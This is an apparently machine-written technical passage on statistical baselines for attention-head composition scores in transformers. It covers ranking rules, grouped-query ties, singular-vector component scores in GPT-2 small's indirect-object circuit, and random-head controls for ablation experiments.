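Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the ranking of head pairs. Neither does dividing every score by the same constant, squaring every score, or converting every score to a p-value with a single null distribution. So these steps can't change which pairs make a top-20 list, only how many pass a cut-off.

A baseline that differs between groups of pairs can reorder edges across groups but not within them. If a researcher subtracts one constant from all query scores and another from all key scores, the ranking within each kind stays the same, but a combined ranking may change.

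Under the isotropic null, all pairs have the same mean, so ranking by z-score differs from ranking by raw score only because the spread varies between pairs. Suppose pair A scores 0.045 and has effective ranks of 10, while pair B scores 0.040 and has effective ranks of 64. Pair B then ranks above pair A by z-score, 11.3 to 4.0, despite its lower raw score.

Using a separate mean as the baseline for each pair can also reverse the ranking of two pairs. Suppose pair A scores 0.045 and pair B scores 0.040. If A's later head averages 0.044 with the earlier heads and B's averages 0.034, then A exceeds its baseline by 0.001 and B exceeds its baseline by 0.006.

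P-values can also rank pairs differently from z-scores. In the earlier table, the two spectra with an effective rank of 10 give the same z-score but p-values that differ by a factor of almost 30.

### Top-k lists, cut-offs, z-scores and p-values

The rules for selecting edges fail in different ways.

| Rule | Result if no heads are connected | Effect of moving to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the k highest scores | k edges | The same k is a different share of all pairs |
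| Take scores above a fixed cut-off | Anything from none to every pair | The same cut-off is a different multiple of chance |
| Take z-scores above a fixed cut-off | A share set by the tail of the null (2.3% above 2 if it is normal) | Width no longer matters, but the number of false edges grows with the number of pairs |
| Take p-values that pass a correction | Usually none, if the null is right | The cut-off adapts to the number of tests |

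Top-k lists work well for drawing diagrams. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that using the 10 highest scores of each kind gave a sparser diagram than using 20, while using 30 gave a much denser one. They note that there may be a better way to choose edges and that the choice may become harder in larger models. The 20 highest scores of one kind cover 0.21% of the head pairs in GPT-2 small. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers of 16 heads and therefore 70,656 pairs, so a list of 20 covers only 0.03% of them.

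A fixed cut-off is stricter in wider models, because the chance level falls as the width grows. A cut-off of 0.05 at d = 768 is the same multiple of chance as 0.022 at d = 4,096. Even with this adjustment, the cut-off would be stricter for some pairs of heads than for others, because the spread of chance scores depends on effective rank.

The choice of random baseline can move a result across the usual 5% significance threshold. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* compares its head sets with two kinds of random sets, 20 of each. Both kinds have the same number of heads in each layer as the original set, and one kind also matches how much the heads attend to the image. One of the original sets beat all 20 attention-matched sets but not all 20 layer-matched ones. Beating all 20 gives a p-value of 0.048, while losing to just one gives 0.095.

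### Tied scores under grouped-query attention

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights but keep their own query weights. This saves memory and speeds up inference. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, for example, has 14 query heads per layer but 2 key-value heads, so 7 query heads share each key-value head. Yamagiwa and colleagues analysed the model by giving every query head a copy of its shared key and value weights.

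The copies produce exact ties in the projection kernel. If seven later heads have identical key weights, they read their keys from the same subspace, so an earlier head's output overlaps equally with all seven. Identical value weights cause the same ties. Yamagiwa and colleagues left this model out of their search for hub heads because so many heads tied for the highest overlap.

Composition scores usually don't tie exactly, because the QK matrix also contains the query weights and the OV matrix also contains the output weights, and these differ between heads. The seven heads' key scores are still likely to be similar, because the heads read the same key subspace, though with different strengths along its directions.

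Ties distort every selection rule. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 54,096 ordered pairs of heads for each kind of composition but only 7,728 distinct key overlaps. A top-20 list of its key connections could therefore contain only three distinct overlaps, each repeated up to seven times, and which copy is left out might depend on the order in which the software stores the heads. Correcting for 54,096 tests would be needlessly strict, and one chance match could produce seven false edges.

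A simple solution for the projection kernel is to test each earlier head once against each later key-value head and draw any resulting edge to the whole group of heads that share it. Query connections don't need this because every head has its own query weights.

### Statistical significance and size of effect

Composition scores have no measurement error, since anyone who computes them correctly from the same weights gets the same numbers. A small p-value means only that random orientations would rarely produce a score that high. When heads use many dimensions, the scores from random orientations hardly vary, so a score only slightly above their average can be highly statistically significant.

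With flat spectra, the projection kernel converts a score of 0.045 to 8.3 shared dimensions out of 64, compared with 5.3 by chance. The 27 standard deviations therefore amount to three extra dimensions. A score of 0.038, which just passes the Bonferroni correction, amounts to about 0.6 of an extra dimension.

In *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply to comments on the microarray article, Efron asks for a better word than "significant", which he calls "definitely misleading for large-scale testing". An empirical null partly addresses the problem because, as *Bagged Empirical Null p-values* (2017) explains, it lets uninteresting cases deviate slightly from the theoretical null. A pair of heads then has to stand out from ordinary pairs, not just from random matrices.

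A researcher can also set a minimum effect size directly. Elhelo and Geva note that their comparison with random matrices would have justified a threshold below 15% for classifying a head's function, but they kept 15% so that each head would encode a substantial share of the relation. A researcher could do the same for composition scores by requiring both a small p-value and a minimum distance above chance, stated as a fraction of the distance from chance to the pair's highest possible score. If the distances are measured between squared scores and the spectra are flat, a score of 0.045 is 5% of the way from chance to the maximum, and a score of 0.038 is 1% of the way.

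## Comparing parts of heads, and testing edges by editing the model

The baselines so far all apply to whole heads. Merullo and colleagues split each head into parts and compared the parts with one another, because whole-head scores had failed to pick out connections they already knew about. They then deleted single parts from the model to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Why whole-head scores missed known connections

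The known connections belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, a set of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had linked to the task of completing text like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mover heads copy a name to the output. Duplicate-token heads detect which name is repeated, and inhibition heads use this information to change a mover head's query so that it attends less to that name. Inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) is known to feed mover head 9.9, but pairs like this did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

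*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied a tiny model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer, a width of 64 and no MLP layers, although Merullo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the score is very noisy in larger models. The model learned to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. Singh and colleagues switched off all but one head in each layer and measured the accuracy of each remaining path. The best path reached 90%, where guessing between the two labels gives 50%. Composition scores also showed the connection between the two heads on that path, as well as the main value connection, but were "way noisier" overall.

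Some of that noise is expected by chance. Singh and colleagues scored the output matrix against the key or value matrix alone, and each of these matrices has rank at most 8 in their model. By the variance formula derived earlier, the standard deviation of the squared chance score is therefore at least 15% of its mean, compared with 2% for heads with flat spectra in GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small needs a different explanation, and the algebra of the score suggests one. The singular value decomposition splits head 1's OV matrix into 64 components, one for each output direction $u_j$. Scoring component j alone against head 2 gives

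$$S_j^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p'_i\,(v'_i\cdot u_j)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\,S_j^2.$$

The squared whole-head score is a weighted average of the squared component scores, so 63 irrelevant components can hide one important one. Suppose both heads have flat spectra, one component of head 1 lies entirely inside the subspace that head 2 reads, and the others score at chance. That component scores 0.125, the maximum, but the whole head scores only 0.039, compared with 0.036 at chance.

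Under the isotropic null, 0.039 is still 8.5 standard deviations above chance, but real pairs vary far more than that null predicts. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 61% of GPT-2 small's query scores are at least 2 standard deviations above chance, and the median among those is 18 standard deviations, so a pair at 8.5 would look ordinary.

### The other 63 components as a baseline

Merullo and colleagues scored each of an inhibition head's 64 components against head 9.9. They number components from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. That component scored 5 standard deviations above the average for its head. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. For value composition, two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 also stood out.

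They also note that component 8.6.2 scores higher than the full matrix of head 8.6. This adds no evidence, because the full matrix's score is an average over its components, and the best component can never score below that average.

Each component of a head is compared with the head's other components, or siblings. All 64 are scored against the same later head and come from the same layer of the same model, so anything that raises all their scores together cancels out. In the earlier example where all heads share 384 dimensions, most components' scores would be surprising under the isotropic null, but no component would stand out from its siblings.

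This baseline detects only concentrated connections. If head 2 reads exactly the subspace that head 1 writes and both spectra are flat, every component scores 0.125, so there are no outliers. Each of those components is still 65 standard deviations above chance under the isotropic null.

That null has a simple form for one component. If head 2 has a flat spectrum of 64 directions, $64\,S_j^2$ is the squared length of a random unit vector's projection onto a 64-dimensional subspace, and follows a beta distribution with parameters 32 and 352. The mean of $S_j^2$ is 1/768, as always, and its standard deviation is 17% of the mean. The spread is over eight times as wide as for two whole heads, because with one component, averaging happens only on the reading side.

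With a spread that wide, the number of components searched matters a good deal. The table gives the best score expected by chance and the score needed to pass a Bonferroni correction at 5%, both calculated here from the beta distribution.

| Components searched | Number | Typical best score by chance | Score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen in advance | 1 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| All components of one head | 64 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
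| All components in the nine layers before head 9.9 | 6,912 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| All components, for all 28,512 scores in GPT-2 small | 1,824,768 | 0.052 | 0.053 |

The fair comparison for a head's top component is therefore 0.043, the largest of 64 draws, rather than the average of 0.036. The figures rise if the reading head has a lower effective rank. With ten equal reading directions, the best of 64 components would typically score 0.055 by chance.

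Five standard deviations is well beyond the largest of 64 draws. If the siblings of 8.6.2 varied as much as the null predicts, its score would be about 0.051, and the probability that any of a head's 64 components scored so high by chance would be about 4 in 100,000. It would also pass in a search of every component that could feed head 9.9, though not in a search of the whole model. (If the reported average and standard deviation include 8.6.2 itself, it lies about 6.5 standard deviations above the other 63 and would pass there too.)

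Splitting both heads into components adds many more tests. Merullo and colleagues did this when they searched for components that feed component 7.9.6 of an inhibition head. GPT-2 small has about 117 million such pairs of components, and each pair's score is the absolute cosine between two directions. A Bonferroni correction would require a cosine of about 0.22.

When Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6, heads in the IOI circuit stood out more clearly than they had with whole-head scores. They judged this by eye and already knew that the starting component was important, so the result doesn't measure the error rate of a search without such knowledge.

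### Removing a component from the model

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt the output and value matrices, and ran the model on IOI prompts. They measured an inhibition score, which is the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

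Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect. These reductions are sizeable for removing one of 64 components in one head, since several inhibition heads do the same job.

Merullo and colleagues also removed the other components one at a time, so the effect of removing one component can be compared with the effects of removing its siblings. In most of the inhibition heads, one or two components accounted for most of the effect. If composition scores were unrelated to the effects of removal, the top-scoring component would also be the most damaging one to remove in only 1 head in 64. The probability that the two would match in at least two of the four inhibition heads would then be about 0.0015.

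In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest. The average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components they had identified, and to 0.04 when they kept each head's strongest component instead. Strength alone therefore doesn't explain the result. However, the comparison favours the identified components, because the researchers had already seen them affect the inhibition score.

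They also replaced a head's output with a scaled copy of one component's output direction. Scaling component 8.10.1 one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Neither random heads nor components with other functions had this effect.

Interventions on a subspace can mislead by activating routes that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped only the activity along the inhibition directions between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. The figures were 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose, and −8% and 0% for their baseline.

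The pattern partly replicates in Pythia-160m. Experiments on the running model identified one inhibition head, 6.6, which feeds mover head 9.5 mainly through component 6.6.2. Adding this component to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. The evidence from composition scores is narrower because Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and Merullo and colleagues say that query and key scores can't be calculated cleanly for such models. They report a strong value-composition score, though, between an induction head, 4.11, and component 6.6.2.

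### A broad connection and an unused one

Merullo and colleagues found no outlier component for key composition between GPT-2 small's previous-token head, also numbered 4.11, and induction head 5.5. Yet experiments leave little doubt that previous-token heads feed induction heads through key composition.

A likely reason is that this connection uses many directions, since a previous-token head must pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before to support induction. The whole-head score does well here. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, for each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score of all the heads that feed it. A search that uses only one of the two kinds of score will therefore miss some connections.

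The other awkward result is that the strongest edge in Merullo and colleagues' search is a false positive, judged by the IOI task. They took the best component from every head before layer 9, and component 8.3.0 had the highest composition score with mover head 9.9. Removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, from a starting value of about 0.7.

The connection may serve a different purpose. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. When Merullo and colleagues added a multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the residual stream, head 9.9's average attention to the word that head 8.3 attended to rose from 9% to 12%. The effect varied between examples, so this is suggestive at best, but it shows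 why a failed edit on one task can't rule out an edge.

### Are singular vectors the right parts?

Singular vectors are a convenient way to divide a head, but the model might not use them as separate channels. Several later studies nonetheless treat them that way. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head as a set of channels in which pairs of QK singular vectors control whether information passes between two tokens. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports that the IOI circuit's mover heads contain several overlapping functions along different singular directions, some of which remain hard to interpret.

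The most direct justification comes from Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model in which they could observe the features, the directions that represent particular concepts. When the model's attention head had to respond to certain pairs of features, its strongest singular vectors aligned with those pairs. They also proved that the alignment is exact when a head responds to one pair and the features are spread evenly in all directions.

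The features in real language models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of alignment, which is that only a few pairs of singular vectors should account for a head's attention to a given token. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, one to four pairs were typically enough. As a control, they applied the earlier spectrum-preserving null to attention, rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. The concentration in a few pairs disappeared, so it wasn't a side effect of the matrices' low rank or uneven spectra.

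This evidence supports dividing heads into singular directions but leaves some doubts about composition scores. Franco and colleagues studied QK matrices, while Merullo and colleagues mostly split the OV matrix of the earlier head. In Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to attention often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A composition score gives these directions very little weight, so it could miss a connection that depends on one of them.

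The relevant directions also change with the input. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, selected them separately for each pair of tokens in GPT-2 small and usually needed 20 or fewer, often two or three. A component score computed from the weights has to use the same directions for every input.

If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors are equally valid singular vectors. If the values are merely close, a small change to the weights can rotate the vectors a lot. A signal midway between two components will then appear as two moderate outliers. This could have happened with the two outlying components of head 3.0, although Merullo and colleagues treat them as a two-dimensional channel.

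One could test for this by rotating a head's 64 output directions at random within the subspace they span and scoring them again. The rotation leaves the overlap between the two heads' subspaces unchanged, so if the largest outlier is usually just as extreme afterward, the singular vectors have no special status for that connection.

### Random heads as controls for ablation

Ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring the damage, needs a baseline just as a composition score does. Removing almost any part of a network changes its output, so ablating the chosen heads has to do more damage than ablating comparable heads.

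*The Communication Map of a Transformer* applies such a control to a group of heads selected from weights. The paper accepted 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 scores as edges and used an algorithm to divide the heads into densely connected communities. One community of 30 heads included all five induction heads. Fixing the outputs of those 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict a repeated sequence of random tokens. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

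That gap is too large to blame on the choice of control, but it doesn't validate the individual edges. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the ability, so any set containing them would do well. A better test of the community's boundary would compare the community with sets made of the five induction heads and 25 random heads.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used many more controls. Huang chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed a copying task. On new examples, removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five.

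It is less clear whether those heads are specific to copying. Ablating them harmed copying more than arithmetic, but the difference from random heads had a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers and the other is in the last. They include neither previous-token head 4.11 nor induction head 5.5, although the task was designed to require induction. Ablation therefore found heads that matter to the output but missed the well-known connection between 4.11 and 5.5.

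Huang also found that an easy programming mistake can invalidate the results. The faulty code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. Its results had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Matching controls by layer is common because ablating heads at different depths does different amounts of damage. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matched by layer for this reason, but in its largest ablation the chosen heads made up more than half of some layers, so too few others were left to form a separate control set. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeated its controls with ten random draws and found that the damage varied widely when the chosen heads were concentrated in layer 0. It concludes that random heads from the same layer are not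 a tight baseline there.

Other properties besides layer are worth matching. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4 31B, removing one head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with output matrices of similar size. Composition scores divide out the size of the weights, but ablation doesn't, so researchers who remove a component such as 8.6.2 should compare it with siblings that have similar singular values.

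A single random set of heads is a poor control. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, the effect of redirecting the attention of random layer-matched heads ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across individual sets, and none of the deliberately chosen sets beat its controls. But when heads were blocked from attending to the image, two of those chosen sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random ones, so the same heads can beat random controls under one intervention and not under another.

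A natural control for edits inside a head is to remove an arbitrary direction. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) trained small models that could learn to remove the part of each head's output that points along the current token's own value vector. This lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats, while the same mechanism with a fixed random direction had no detectable effect.

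To check whether the effects of editing single heads in trained models were repeatable, Basavaraj and Kumar measured them on two halves of the same text collection. The correlation between halves was 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. A weak relationship between composition scores and edit effects in a model like Pythia-160M could therefore be due to noisy measurements of those effects as much as to uninformative scores.

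### What edits and p-values can establish

A researcher can calculate a p-value for the composition score of every pair of heads in a model without choosing a particular task. But the p-value can't show that the model ever uses the connection between two heads on real text.

An edit can show that behaviour depends on a component, as it did for most of the inhibition heads. The result applies only to the task and texts tested, and a null result is hard to interpret because other heads may compensate. In the model that Singh and colleagues studied, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the model could reach 98% with that head alone. They found most of the redundant heads only by switching off everything else.

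Removing a component also doesn't test a single edge. Deleting 8.6.2 changes the input to every later part of the model, including the MLP layer between heads 8.6 and 9.9, so part of the drop in inhibition could come through that layer. A stricter edit would subtract the component's output only from the vector that head 9.9 uses to compute its queries. Repeating this for the other 63 components would give a baseline for that one edge, with a smallest possible p-value of 1/64.
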